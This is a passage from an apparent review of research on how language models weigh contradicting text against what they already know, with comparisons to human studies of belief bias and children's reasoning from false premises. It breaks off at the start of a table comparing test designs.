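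The persuasion score also ignores which answer the model moves towards. If the fifth context had moved half of the probability to Maribor instead of Oz, its score would be the same. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) corrects this by measuring movement towards a chosen target. In the simplest version, the score is the target's probability with the context minus its probability without it. If the model gives Oz no chance without a context, the Oz sentence scores 0.5 towards Oz, and a sentence that moved the model to Maribor would score 0. A more general version gives partial credit for near misses, so moving a film rating from 1 to 4 counts as progress towards 5. When Nguyen and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on false statements about official languages, some statements scored highly even though the model's final answer didn't match them, so counting answers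 would have missed their effect.

### Before and after the model has answered

Xie and colleagues found that a passage supporting the model's own answer made it more resistant to text that contradicted that answer. Jeripity Venkata tested whether having already answered the question has a similar effect. The study used 450 facts from PopQA, a set of questions mostly about films, books and other creative works, and made 9,970 requests to five models. It divided the facts into three equal groups by monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page, which ranged from 27 to almost 500,000.

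Each model first answered every question with no document. It then received a contradicting sentence, such as "The director of *Supercock* is David Nutter" (the director was Gus Trikonis), in three conditions. In the first, the sentence came before the question. In the second, the prompt also included the model's earlier answer. In the third, the earlier answer appeared as the model's own turn in a conversation, and the user then presented the sentence as coming from a new source that disagreed. The table shows how often the models gave the answer in the sentence. The last two columns divide the third condition by popularity.

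| Model | Sentence alone | With reminder | After answering | After answering, least popular | After answering, most popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 94.2% | 85.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 98.2% | 84.0% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 80.2% | 53.4% | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 84.6% | 53.8% |

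When given only the sentence, four of the five models followed it almost every time, even for the most popular facts. The sentence contained no evidence, so a model doesn't need a persuasive passage to follow a text. This fits the idea that name-swapped passages fail because they contain clues to the original answer, which a single sentence is too short to include.

After answering, every model followed the sentence less often, and popularity began to matter. In a statistical analysis of this condition, each 2.7-fold increase in page views lowered the odds of following the sentence by 31 to 40 percent, depending on the model. The effect was clear in every model except Gemini, where it disappeared under some ways of counting answers that matched neither the sentence nor the model's original answer. Such answers made up a quarter of DeepSeek's, so its 53 percent rate of following the sentence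 makes it seem to have kept its original answer more often than it did. Excluding them raises the rate to about 72 percent.

Only the third condition's prompt announced that a new source disagreed. This announcement may have alerted the models to the conflict or made them treat the sentence as one claim among several, so Jeripity Venkata is not quite right to attribute the change between the second and third conditions to the structure of the conversation alone. An experiment would have to vary the announcement and the earlier turn separately to find out which one matters.

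The effect of popularity is also hard to interpret. Without a document, the models answered only 40 to 62 percent of the questions correctly, and the study did not check whether they would repeat their answers when the question was reworded. Many of the "beliefs" about obscure films were probably guesses, which are easier to override. In the reminder condition, Llama followed the sentence on 83 percent of the questions it had originally got wrong and 57 percent of those it had got right. Popularity may therefore partly measure whether the model has a belief at all. The paper acknowledges that its main analysis did not control for this.

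Models may instead resist a text when it contradicts a fact that seldom changes. The study tested this by counting how often editors had revised each subject's entry in Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia. The counts were unrelated to popularity and did not predict resistance. But they included edits to every part of an entry, not just the fact in question, and some of the facts, such as who directed a film, don't change.

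The software drew false answers at random from other facts of the same kind, so some of the sentences were absurd. In one, Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE, was the father of the American senator Rand Paul. Some of Llama's resistance to the sentence alone came from cases like this. The scoring, which looked for matching text, could also miss short surnames. Most importantly, results from single invented sentences about creative works may not predict well what models do with real documents.

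### What the user asks for

The instructions had the largest effect in Jeripity Venkata's study. For 100 of the facts, the models were given the same contradicting sentence with two different instructions. One was to use only the document, and the other was to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors. When told to use only the document, all five models had a context-following rate of 100 percent. When told to use their own knowledge, the rate fell to 6 percent for GPT-5.5, 8 percent for Claude, 12 percent for Gemini, 51 percent for Llama and 71 percent for DeepSeek.

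These rates exclude answers that matched neither source. The separate results for each level of popularity imply that, out of all 100 answers, GPT-5.5 and Claude followed the sentence 5 times each, Gemini 6, Llama 41 and DeepSeek 63. By this count Gemini followed the sentence about as rarely as GPT-5.5 and Claude, although it had followed it 96 percent of the time after answering. Gemini therefore deferred in the conversation by default, not because it was unable to use what it knew.

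*Task Matters*, by Sun and colleagues, studies instructions more thoroughly, with longer texts and five tasks. The first task is to copy out the sentence that answers the question, which needs no knowledge of the subject. The second is to answer from the document alone, and the third is to ignore the document and answer from the model's own beliefs. The fourth is to report both the model's own answer and the document's. The fifth is to report both answers from two documents that disagree.

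They also varied how plausible the text was. Suppose a model believes that boulders thrown out by an impact carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. A text can agree with this, contradict it plausibly (the gravity of Mars caused the grooves) or contradict it implausibly (aliens made them at a dance party). The plausible contradictions came from existing collections of questions with more than one defensible answer, and GPT-4o wrote the implausible ones. Except in the copying task, the models chose from four options. The table shows the accuracy of three open models, meaning how often they gave the answer the task called for.

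| Model and task | Text agrees | Plausible contradiction | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, document only | 87% | 70% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, document only | 79% | 47% | 43% |
| Mistral-7B, document only | 65% | 29% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, own belief only | 77% | 26% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, own belief only | 83% | 49% | 63% |
| Mistral-7B, own belief only | 63% | 18% | 51% |

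GPT-5.2, the one commercial model in the study, scored about 31 points lower on the document-only task when the text was implausible than when it agreed with what the model knew. Both Qwen models dropped further, by 36 and 46 points, according to the paper's detailed results, although the paper calls GPT-5.2's drop the largest. GPT-5.2's drop is still striking, because it is a strong model and was explicitly told to use only the document. The models copied the answer from implausible texts about as well as from plausible ones, or better, so they could find it, and this pattern of errors resembles belief bias in people.

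The opposite error, following the document when told to ignore it, was even larger. On this task, GPT-5.2's accuracy was 89 percent when the text agreed with what it knew, 34 percent when the text contradicted it plausibly, and 72 percent when the contradiction was implausible. Models are thus less likely to follow an implausible text than a plausible one, whether the task is to use the text or to ignore it. Mistral is an exception, since it did somewhat better with implausible texts than with plausible ones on the document-only task.

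GPT-5.2's 34 percent looks inconsistent with the result for GPT-5.5, which almost always ignored the contradicting sentence when told to. The difference probably comes more from the test materials than from the model versions. Jeripity Venkata's prompt gave one bare sentence and warned that the document might contain errors. Sun and colleagues supplied realistic passages on questions where the opposing answer was often defensible. A model that changes its answer to such a question may be responding sensibly, even though it has disobeyed the instruction.

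They also compared two ways of strengthening a plausible text. Adding an explanation of why the text's answer was right made models follow it more, which improved results when the task was to use only the document and worsened them when the task was to use their own belief. Repeating the original passage until it was as long as the version with the explanation helped at least as much on the document-only task and hurt less on the own-belief task. Repetition adds no evidence, so it is hard to say that evidence persuaded the models.

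Conflict can also affect a model that grades other models' answers. A grader should check each answer against the official one, regardless of its own beliefs. In one case, the question was whether toothache can be treated at home, and the official answer was "yes". The model under test repeated the document's advice to use motor oil, and GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous. On a sample of 50 answers, GPT-4o agreed with human graders less than they agreed with each other (0.79 against 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement).

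### Size, later training and the wording of the question

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 open models on prompts with the simplest kind of conflict, such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". The models came from four families (Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral 3), and the largest had 32 billion parameters. The main test used 47,299 prompts about capitals, and smaller tests covered athletes' sports, book authors, official languages, and company founders and headquarters.

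Larger models gave the memorised answer more often, with a correlation of 0.53 across all the tests. Longpre and colleagues had found the same with T5, whose memorization ratio on familiar questions rose from under 15 percent in the smallest version to at least 50 percent in the largest. One reason is that larger models know more. To measure this, Fouilhé and colleagues also asked the questions without the conflicting statement. GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name the author of any book in the test. They had seemed to follow the context over their own knowledge on these questions, but the context contradicted nothing they knew. For capitals and official languages, models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled 85 percent or more of the answers, so the context did contradict what they knew.

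Very small models may also be copying the nearest city name in the text without using the meaning of the sentence. The smallest Pythia model preferred the false capital 96 percent of the time after a sentence naming it as the capital, and 97 percent of the time when "not" was added to that sentence. For the largest Pythia model, adding "not" cut the figure from 51 to 9 percent.

After learning to predict text, most models go through *post-training*, in which developers train them to follow instructions, hold conversations or reason before they answer. The table shows how post-training changed the share of memorised answers, in percentage points, compared with versions of the same models without it.

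| Post-trained models | Capitals | Book authors | Official languages | All six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | −10 | −11 | −32 | −13 |
| Ministral 3 Instruct | +41 | +38 | +10 | +21 |
| Ministral 3 Reasoning | −14 | +5 | −18 | −5 |

On average, post-training made Qwen3 follow the context more and Ministral 3 Instruct follow it less, but some individual results went the other way. On questions about book authors, post-training lowered the share of memorised answers by 60 percentage points in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model but raised it by 7 in the 14-billion-parameter one. Post-training therefore has no consistent effect on how closely models follow a text, and the effect seems to depend on choices that each developer makes.

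The wording of the question had an even larger effect. After the sentence with the false capital, Qwen3-14B gave the memorised capital 0 percent of the time when the prompt had the form "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", 71 percent when it continued "The capital of Poland is", and 95 percent when it continued "Of course, the capital of Poland is". Perhaps the "Q" and "A" suggest a reading exercise and "of course" suggests common knowledge. The rate varied by similarly large amounts in most of the newer models, so a rate measured with a single wording is weak evidence of how firmly a model holds a belief.

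The effect of popularity proved less general than earlier work suggested. In 17 of the 31 models, the memorised answer was clearly more common for countries that people write about more often, but Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B showed no such pattern. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that these two models were trained on so much text that it covered even rarely mentioned countries well. A simpler explanation for Qwen3-14B is that it almost never gave the memorised answer to this form of the question, whatever the country, so popularity could have little effect.

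They also confirmed that models follow a fluent passage more often than a bare statement. Replacing the single false sentence with a supporting passage of about 120 tokens (words or parts of words) increased following in all 31 models, by 1 to 57 points. In the Pythia models, however, an irrelevant paragraph about plant cells could also increase following when placed between the false statement and the question. In Pythia-2.8B, it raised following from 29 to 93 percent. In many Qwen3 and Ministral 3 models, the same paragraph reduced following, by as much as 39 points. Some of the apparent effect of good evidence may therefore come from the length and layout of the prompt, at least in older models.

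### What happens inside the model

Each layer of a language model contains *attention heads*, which carry information from earlier words to the position where the model produces the next word. One head might carry "London" forward from the false statement, while another carries information about Poland that helps the model recall Warsaw.

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick found in 2023 that some attention heads promote the answer in the context and others the memorised one, as Fouilhé and colleagues recount. Sun and colleagues describe a later method by Jin and co-workers that prunes or alters the heads responsible for the conflict. But Li, Chen and Tong reported in 2025 that "context heads" and "memory heads" can switch roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict, and that the effects of altering several heads don't simply add up. A memory head that researchers switch off to make a model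 follow documents may therefore promote the context's answer on another prompt. This role switching fits the large effects of wording, since heads with fixed roles would presumably give more stable results.

Fouilhé and colleagues also looked at which layers show a preference for one answer. They used the *logit lens*, which converts the activations at each layer into word probabilities as if that layer were the last. On 500 prompts about capitals per condition, the probabilities of the true and false capitals separated decisively only in the second half of the layers, in all the model families. This shows where the preference becomes readable, but earlier layers could already contain it in a form that the logit lens cannot convert into words.

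### Why larger open models resist and frontier models follow

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 followed a bare contradicting sentence at least 98 percent of the time, although the strongest commercial models should resist most if larger models resist more. Differences in the facts tested explain part of this discrepancy. Nearly every large model knows the capital of Poland, whereas the commercial models got many of the film and book questions wrong even without a document. But they also followed the sentence on 99 percent of the most popular facts, many of which they must have known.

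How the researchers presented the conflict probably matters more. Fouilhé and colleagues gave every model plain text to continue, without the special formatting that marks a user's message in a chat. They did this to treat all the models alike, but acknowledge that it is unfair to reasoning models, which had only ten tokens to answer. Jeripity Venkata's models received the sentence as a user's message. Chat models learn in post-training that users supply information because they want it used, so accepting the sentence for the sake of the conversation is a natural default.

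Size mainly affects whether a model has a firm belief, while post-training affects whether it uses that belief when the context disagrees. GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini had usable beliefs, because they rejected nearly all sentences of the same kind once the user asked for their own knowledge. Qwen3-14B did much the same without being instructed to, when "of course" replaced the question-and-answer format. A model can therefore follow the context almost every time and still have strong prior beliefs. The two open models in Jeripity Venkata's study differed from the commercial ones mainly in obeying the instruction to use their own knowledge less well, and Llama also resisted popular facts by default.

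This explanation is only likely, because it combines studies that differ in their models, facts, prompts and scoring. The missing experiment would test models of several sizes, before and after post-training, on the same well-known facts, presented both as plain text and as chat messages. If the explanation is right, larger models should resist contradictions more than smaller ones in plain text, and the chat format should remove most of that difference in model families trained to defer to users.

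## What changes when a text is offered as fiction or supposition?

The false texts in the previous experiments mostly looked like statements of fact. A writer can also present a falsehood openly, by telling a story or saying "suppose". The reader then only has to work out what follows from the text, not whether it is true. Young children reason much better from false premises presented this way. There is less evidence that language models benefit, partly because many of the tests given to models are less demanding than the children's tasks.

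### Make-believe and young children

In an experiment published in 1988, the psychologists Maria da Graça Dias and Paul Harris gave children problems such as "All cats bark. Rex is a cat. Does Rex bark?" Some children only heard the problems, while others watched toys act them out as a game. The children who saw the game answered more accurately, especially when the premises contradicted what they knew.

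The toys might have helped only as reminders, since a toy fish hanging in a tree makes "all fish live in trees" hard to forget. Dias and Harris tested this in *Realidade X Fantasia* (1988), with three experiments at schools in Oxford. They used eight problems, four with the answer "yes" and four with the answer "no". One of the "no" problems was "All fish live in trees. Tot is a fish. Does he live in water?" The children first stated the real facts, such as where fish live and what noise cats make. The children also repeated both premises of each problem before answering it.

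In the first experiment, 20 children aged about six solved four problems with the toys in view and four after the experimenter had hidden them. They got 94 percent right with the toys in view and 95 percent with them hidden. In the second, the experimenter presented a wooden box with a peephole as another planet where everything was different. Ten children looked at the toys inside and got 98 percent right, while ten who only heard the experimenter describe what was there got 89 percent. The difference was not statistically reliable, but a comparison with only ten children per group could miss a modest benefit from seeing the toys.

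The third experiment used no toys and tested 32 four-year-olds and 32 six-year-olds. Half of each age group heard the problems in a normal voice. For the other half, the experimenter pretended to come from another planet and described in a dramatic voice what happened there. The children also explained their answers. Some explanations referred to the premises, some to the real world, and the rest were arbitrary.

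| Age and presentation | Correct answers | Explanations from the premises (out of 8) | Explanations from the real world (out of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years, normal voice | 18% | 0.0 | 2.9 |
| 4 years, another planet | 54% | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 6 years, normal voice | 60% | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 6 years, another planet | 93% | 5.6 | 0.4 |

Guessing would give 50 percent, so the four-year-olds who scored 18 percent were mostly answering from what they knew about cats and fish. Make-believe raised four-year-olds' scores only to about chance, and most of their explanations were still arbitrary. Many may have stopped answering from their own knowledge without starting to reason from the premises. However, four-year-olds answered correctly in all 21 cases where they appealed to the premises. The result for six-year-olds is much clearer.

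The experiment doesn't show which part of the make-believe helped. Dias and Harris say that the groups differed only in the experimenter's tone of voice, but by their own description the planet group also heard about another world and heard the main premise twice. The normal-voice group had been told "let's pretend" that everything in the stories was true, so an invitation to pretend was not enough by itself, at least for the four-year-olds. In further experiments in 1990, Dias and Harris again found that a make-believe setting helped. Children seem to stop needing one at about age ten.

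All eight problems were also valid arguments with a definite answer. The answer to some was "no", so a habit of saying yes can't explain the results, but none tested whether the children could recognise when the premises left a conclusion open. Young children often accept such conclusions, for example that an animal with legs must be a dog because all dogs have legs. Make-believe made the children readier to reason from premises, but the results don't show that it made them better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones.

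Invented subjects may help for a different reason, since the child knows nothing that could contradict the premises. Dias and Harris describe a 1984 study by Hawkins and co-workers that used made-up creatures such as "merds". Children who began with these problems gave more correct answers, and more explanations based on the premises, than children who began with other kinds. Corriveau, Chen and Harris (2015) describe experiments in which an adult told children about an invisible Princess Alice. The children believed the adult and acted on what they were told, and older children especially took a light going out as a sign from the princess that they had guessed wrong. An invisible princess is at least as strange as a barking cat, but children have no experience of Princess Alice to set against what they are told, as they do with cats.

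Earlier comparisons between cultures had suggested that people learn at school to reason from premises for their own sake. *Logical reasoning and fantasy contexts* (Dias, Roazzi and colleagues, 2005) compared three groups of five-year-olds: middle-class schoolchildren in England, middle-class schoolchildren in Brazil, and children from poor Brazilian families who had never been to school. The children judged valid arguments from "if" statements. Presenting the arguments as make-believe eliminated the differences between children with and without schooling. This supports Dias and Harris's view that school may encourage this way of reasoning but doesn't create it. The unschooled children were also poorer, so lack of schooling may not fully explain any difficulty they had with the ordinary presentation.

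### Adults and obviously false premises

Adults can reason from false premises without a story, but even educated adults find it difficult, according to Markovits and Doyon in *Information processing and reasoning with premises that are empirically false*. In *General aptitude and the assumption of truth in deductively rational reasoning*, Schroyens, Fleerackers and Maes (2010) ran two experiments with 117 and 245 people. Some people kept assuming that a premise was true despite what they knew, which took time and effort, while others gave up the assumption. Telling people to reason logically doesn't reliably help. Saelen, Markovits and Klein (2008), in *The Effects of Instructions on Reasoning with Stereotypical Premises*, found that it reduced the effect of a premise's content in one study but not in another.

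*A Curious Belief-Bias Effect* (2007) proposed that people accept a false conclusion more easily when the premises are clearly false than when they are fairly believable. The idea is that instructions to reason logically allow people to suppress what they know about the world, and that a clearly false premise makes this easier. Two studies supported it. The whale syllogism should therefore be fairly hard, because "all mammals can walk" sounds almost right and the reader may not notice that ordinary knowledge no longer applies. It should be easier to reason from "all fish live in trees", which is clearly false.

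Sun and colleagues told language models to answer from a document alone, and the models mostly showed the reverse, following absurd documents less often than plausible ones. The two results may be compatible, because the people knew they were doing a reasoning exercise, where an absurd premise confirms that the real world doesn't matter, whereas the models received a document, where an absurd claim is a sign of a bad source. Giving models the same absurd passages labelled as fiction could test this explanation. If it is right, the label should remove most of the difference between absurd and plausible documents.

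Some researchers use fictional settings to make false premises more acceptable to adults. *Effects of Depressed Mood on Syllogistic Reasoning* argues that obviously false premises could make participants less willing to think hard. It therefore set problems with unbelievable conclusions, such as that all grapes glow in the dark, in a garden with "radical genetic transformations", and problems with believable conclusions in a normal garden. This probably made the task seem more sensible to participants, but because the setting and the believability of the conclusion always changed together, a difference between the two kinds of problem could come from either.

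### What readers carry into a story and out of it

Adults adjust quickly to what is normal in a story. In *When Peanuts Fall in Love* (2006), Nieuwland and Van Berkum measured a brain response that is larger when a word fits badly with what came before. After a short story about a peanut that sings and falls in love, the response was larger to reading that the peanut was "salted" than that it was "in love", although "salted" would be the better fit without the story.

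However, people don't set their own knowledge aside completely. *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (2007) found that knowing how an event had turned out could impair adults' reasoning about what someone else would believe about it. A reader who knows where the murderer is hiding may similarly overestimate how obvious the hiding place is to the detective.

Errors can also pass from a story into a reader's beliefs about the world. In *Learning Facts from Fiction* (2003), Marsh, Meade and Roediger had people read short stories containing some wrong facts and then take a general knowledge test. Reading a wrong fact made people more likely to give it as an answer. Marsh and Fazio later found that warning people beforehand that fiction can contain errors did not prevent this. The effect probably occurs because readers expect only some parts of a story to be made up. A reader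 who goes along with an invented detective still expects the author to get the capital of Russia right, which is usually reasonable.

### Language models restating false and invented data

*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison of true, false and invented material in language models. Nine open models turned small sets of data into sentences. Each item had three parts, such as "Battle of White Mountain, date, 1620". The factual versions came from questions about Czech and Slovak local knowledge. The researchers made counterfactual versions by swapping in other real names, dates and places of the same type, and fictional versions by swapping in invented ones. The models wrote in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers.

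Another language model, Kimi K3, scored how faithfully each text reported its data, from 1 to 5. For the 912 items that existed in all three versions, the average was 4.49 for factual data, 4.46 for fictional data and 4.44 for counterfactual data. The drops from the factual average, 0.030 and 0.049 before rounding, are statistically reliable but tiny. Language mattered far more, with an average of 4.87 in English and 3.46 in Upper Sorbian.

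The conflict may have been weak because the models often didn't know the facts, and a counterfactual item can't contradict a belief that a model doesn't have. Kochelka and colleagues chose local knowledge partly because training text covers it less well. When they asked the models to sort the data into factual, counterfactual and fictional, the best model was right 54 percent of the time. The three smallest were right between 33 and 36 percent of the time, close to the 33 percent expected from guessing. One small model, Tiny Aya, called 78 percent of the data fictional, so it must have mistaken many real facts for inventions.

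But this is not the whole explanation, because the two largest models reported data faithfully even when the data apparently conflicted with their prior beliefs. They scored 4.94 on data that they had themselves classified as factual and 4.92 on data they had classified as counterfactual.

Telling the models to treat the data as authoritative, and not to correct it or add disclaimers, didn't help. The average score changed by −0.012, and 88 percent of the texts got the same score as before. The original instructions were already to use only the data supplied and to preserve every value, so the new ones added little.

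In a few clear cases, a model followed its own belief over the data. Llama 4 Scout wrote that the Battle of White Mountain took place in 1620 when the data gave 2013. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl, because Kryl had not yet been born. One would expect a model to reject these dates, since both are absurd and the battle is famous. All nine models ran with extended reasoning off or set low, and a model that reasons at length might correct such data more or less often.

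#### When the judge causes the effect

When Kochelka and colleagues had DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview score the same texts, the penalty for counterfactual data was 0.177, more than three times as large. A researcher who had used only this judge would probably have concluded that models distort data they don't believe.

The researchers scored 540 of the texts themselves and used them to improve the instructions for the judges. DeepSeek's score was within one point of the human score on 81 percent of these texts. On 108 new texts, its agreement with the human scores fell from 0.56 to 0.35, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kimi K3's agreement was 0.71 on both sets. Claude Opus 5 did slightly better but was too expensive to run on more than 100,000 texts.

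Even Kimi K3's scores were biased toward factual data. On the texts that people had also scored, its scores were higher than theirs by 0.35 points for factual data and 0.16 for counterfactual data. This difference of 0.19 is nearly four times the penalty for counterfactual data found using Kimi K3's scores. The penalty could therefore come entirely from the judge, and the models might even be slightly more faithful to counterfactual data. We can't simply subtract 0.19 from the penalty, because the researchers deliberately chose a sample with more bad texts than usual.

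It isn't clear why the judges favoured factual data. DeepSeek called 45 percent of the counterfactual sentences factual, and neither judge was harsher than people on the sentences it took to be counterfactual. Both findings count against the explanation that the judges mark down sentences they believe to be false. When the researchers told DeepSeek which kind of data each text came from, it raised its scores by 0.15 on average, mostly for counterfactual data, and agreed less with people. Being told that the falsehood was deliberate seems to have made it too lenient. So a judge that agrees fairly well with people overall can still favour one of the conditions an experiment is meant to compare.

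### Reasoning from a supposition

A model can restate false data without working out what the data imply. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) tested models on questions that need both a supposition and ordinary knowledge. For example, if Paris were in Italy, which country would the Eiffel Tower be in? To answer "Italy", a model has to give up its belief that Paris is in France but keep its belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

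In their main test, they told the model to assume that one event causes another, then asked a yes-or-no question about a possible consequence. They tested GPT-4o, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and GPT-5 in its reasoning mode. They also gave GPT-4o extra training, called *fine-tuning*, on 160 worked examples. The table shows approximate accuracy, and random guessing would score 50 percent.

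| What the assumption does | Example | Without fine-tuning | GPT-4o with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats something known | Excessive rain causes flooding. Does it damage infrastructure? | 90–100% | 90–100% |
| Adds something new | Excessive rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. Does it improve his health? | 60–75% | About 90% |
| Contradicts something known | Excessive rain makes deserts expand. Does it help cacti grow? | Near 50% | Slightly higher |
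| Is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does excessive rain cause flooding? | High, and nearly perfect for GPT-5 | Higher than GPT-4o without it |

Yamin and colleagues conclude that models struggle to combine a supposition with what they know. This is probably right for the models they tested, but the near-chance result is weaker evidence than it looks. In the cactus example, someone could accept that rain makes deserts expand and still doubt that the extra rain would be good for cacti. The researchers also asked whether one event "logically" causes another, which is an odd question, and invited the model to extrapolate beyond what it had been told. Without human answers to the same questions, we can't easily tell how many of the errors were reasonable disagreements. OpenAI has also released much stronger models since GPT-5.

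The result differs sharply from Jeripity Venkata's, in which GPT-5.5 almost always gave the answer stated in a bare false sentence. GPT-5.5 only had to repeat a name from that sentence, whereas the answer here depended on a further step that the prompt did not contain. That extra step probably explains much of the gap, although the models also differ.

#### What fine-tuning teaches

To study the problem without the influence of commercial training, Yamin and colleagues trained small models from scratch on a made-up world of entities and relations. The models learned individual facts and how to combine two of them. The researchers then fine-tuned them on suppositions of three kinds, in equal numbers:

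- **The supposition changes the first step.** If Paris were in Spain, what language would people speak there? The model has to accept the move and recall that people in Spain speak Spanish.
- **The supposition changes the second step.** If Paris were in Italy, which country would the Eiffel Tower be in? The model has to recall that the tower is in Paris and then apply the supposition.
- **The supposition is irrelevant.** If New York were in Canada, which country would the Eiffel Tower be in? The answer is still France.

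The models first learned to repeat whatever the supposition named, which gives the right answer to the second kind of question, "Italy", without any reasoning. With more training, they improved on the first kind but got worse at the second. They never did well when the supposition was irrelevant, even though it was irrelevant in a third of the training examples. Fine-tuning taught them to use suppositions but not to recognise which questions a supposition affects. In the test about causes, fine-tuning also lowered the accuracy of the larger Llama 3.1 8B when the assumption was irrelevant.

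Fine-tuning on any material can make a model forget earlier knowledge, so the researchers also trained the small models to write out the steps of ordinary two-step questions. Accuracy reached 100 percent, which suggests that the difficulty is in overriding knowledge selectively. Mixing suppositions into the original training worked much better, and accuracy approached 100 percent even on the hardest kind of question. The models learned faster when a special marker identified the suppositions as statements not meant as facts. The planet gave the children a similar signal, but it helped them with a single problem, while the marker helped the models learn.

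The small models relied too much on the supposition, whereas GPT-4o and GPT-5 seemed to rely too much on what they had already learned. Yamin and colleagues suggest this is because companies train commercial models to stick to the facts. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it, and the small models also differ from the GPT models in size, in what they learned and in the questions they answered.

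Using a single type of question can mislead. On the Eiffel Tower question, a model that copies "Italy" and a model that works out the answer would both have a context-following rate of 100 percent. The Spanish question distinguishes them because the word "Spanish" does not appear in the supposition.

### Nineteen ways to put a false claim

Du and colleagues' London example comes from EoBench, a test of how the wording of a false claim affects whether a model follows it. They put 3,462 false claims into 19 forms each, including commands, suppositions, reported beliefs, formal language and sarcasm. They tested 18 open models and analysed 16, excluding two that had learned too few of the true answers. The table shows six of the forms and their effect compared with a random ranking of all 19.

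| Form | Example | Does accepting the sentence mean accepting the claim? | Effect on following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | Remember that London is the capital of France. | Yes | More |
| Supposition | Suppose London is the capital of France. | Only while supposing it | More |
| Counterfactual | If Berlin weren't Germany's capital, London would be France's. | No | Less |
| Conditional with a true condition | If Berlin is Germany's capital, then London is France's. | Yes | No clear effect |
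| Reported belief | My brother believes the capital of France is London. | No | Less |
| Weak claim | The capital of France might be London. | No | Less |

After each sentence, the models answered plain questions about whether Paris is the capital of France and whether London is. For a counterfactual or a reported belief, "Paris" is the correct answer even if the reader trusts the sentence. The brother may well believe that London is the capital, but he is wrong. The sentence about Berlin only says what would be true in other circumstances, and it suggests that London is not the capital. A model that answers "London" has misunderstood these sentences, so a low context-following rate on them is a sign of good reading.

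Suppositions are harder to score. Someone who says "Suppose London is the capital of France. Is London the capital of France?" could be asking about the supposed world, where the answer is yes, or the real one, where it is no, so neither answer is clearly wrong. A question such as "In that case, which city would the French president work in?" would remove the ambiguity and require the model to use the supposition. EoBench's results for suppositions show how models interpret an unclear question rather than how well they can suppose.

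A conditional with a true condition, such as "If Berlin is the capital of Germany, then London is the capital of France", is perhaps the most informative form. Since Berlin is the capital of Germany, anyone who accepts the sentence has to accept that London is the capital of France, but reaching that conclusion takes a simple inference that a plain statement does not require. Comparing the two forms for each model would show whether the inference makes the model less likely to follow the context, although the sentence's strangeness might also have that effect.

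The findings on suppositions and counterfactuals are not very secure. In the ACL conference version of their paper, Du and colleagues found fewer reliable effects, and none for either form. Commands and appeals to authority made models follow the claim more in both versions, and weak claims made them follow it less. The statistical test also compares the average rank of each form across models, so it shows which forms are consistently more persuasive but not by how much.

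Larger models generally followed the false claims less, and in several model families the differences between kinds of wording grew with size. Larger models may be more sensitive to how a speaker words a claim. Or the smallest models may follow nearly every claim, as the smallest Gemma model did, so wording can make little difference. Post-trained models mostly followed the claims less than versions without post-training. Qwen3-8B was an exception and followed them 18 points more often after post-training, which agrees with what Fouilhé and colleagues found for the Qwen3 family.

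### Copying a story, reasoning inside it and leaving it

If a text says that all fish live in trees, a reader can be asked three kinds of question about it. The reader can answer "Where do fish live in the story?" by copying from the text. Answering "Would a forest fire be dangerous for Tot the fish?" requires combining the false premise with real knowledge about fires. To answer "Where do real fish live?", the reader has to set the text aside and use real knowledge alone. A reader can do well on one kind of question and badly on another.

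Copying is easy for both people and models. The four-year-olds repeated "all fish live in trees" and then still answered from their own knowledge, so they hadn't forgotten the premise. Large models restate false data almost perfectly, and Sun and colleagues' models were no worse at copying from the absurd documents than from the others. A test that only requires copying will therefore greatly overstate how readily readers set their beliefs aside when they have to reason.

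Make-believe helped children reason from false premises, raising six-year-olds' accuracy from 60 to 93 percent. None of these model studies closely matches that experiment. Kochelka and colleagues told models to treat the data as authoritative, and accuracy didn't improve, but the models had little room to improve, and calling data authoritative is nearly the opposite of calling it make-believe. Yamin and colleagues asked models to assume false premises but didn't vary how they introduced them. To repeat the children's experiment with models, researchers would present the same false premises as a plain statement, a supposition and a story, then ask a question whose answer doesn't appear in the text. An improvement like the children's would suggest that some apparent failures of reasoning come from uncertainty about whether to accept the premises.

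People and models differ most in what they retain after reading a story. A person can recall an error from a novel weeks later, with nothing to remind them that it came from fiction. Reading a story doesn't change a model's parameters, so the error doesn't carry over to a new conversation without the text. It can persist only if something stores the text and supplies it again, or if developers later train the model on it.

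Within a conversation, some models have more trouble than others setting aside a text they were given. When Jeripity Venkata's instructions said to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 nearly always ignored the false sentence, but DeepSeek V3 usually kept following it. Those sentences were presented as fact, and models might more easily set aside a text presented as fiction from the start. But this can't be assumed, because people in the experiments with human readers learned errors from stories even though they knew they were reading stories.

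## How should a test be designed, and what can it borrow from psychology?

The table compares the usual design of belief-bias experiments with that of knowledge-conflict tests.

| | Belief-bias experiments with people | Knowledge-conflict tests of models |
|---|---|---|
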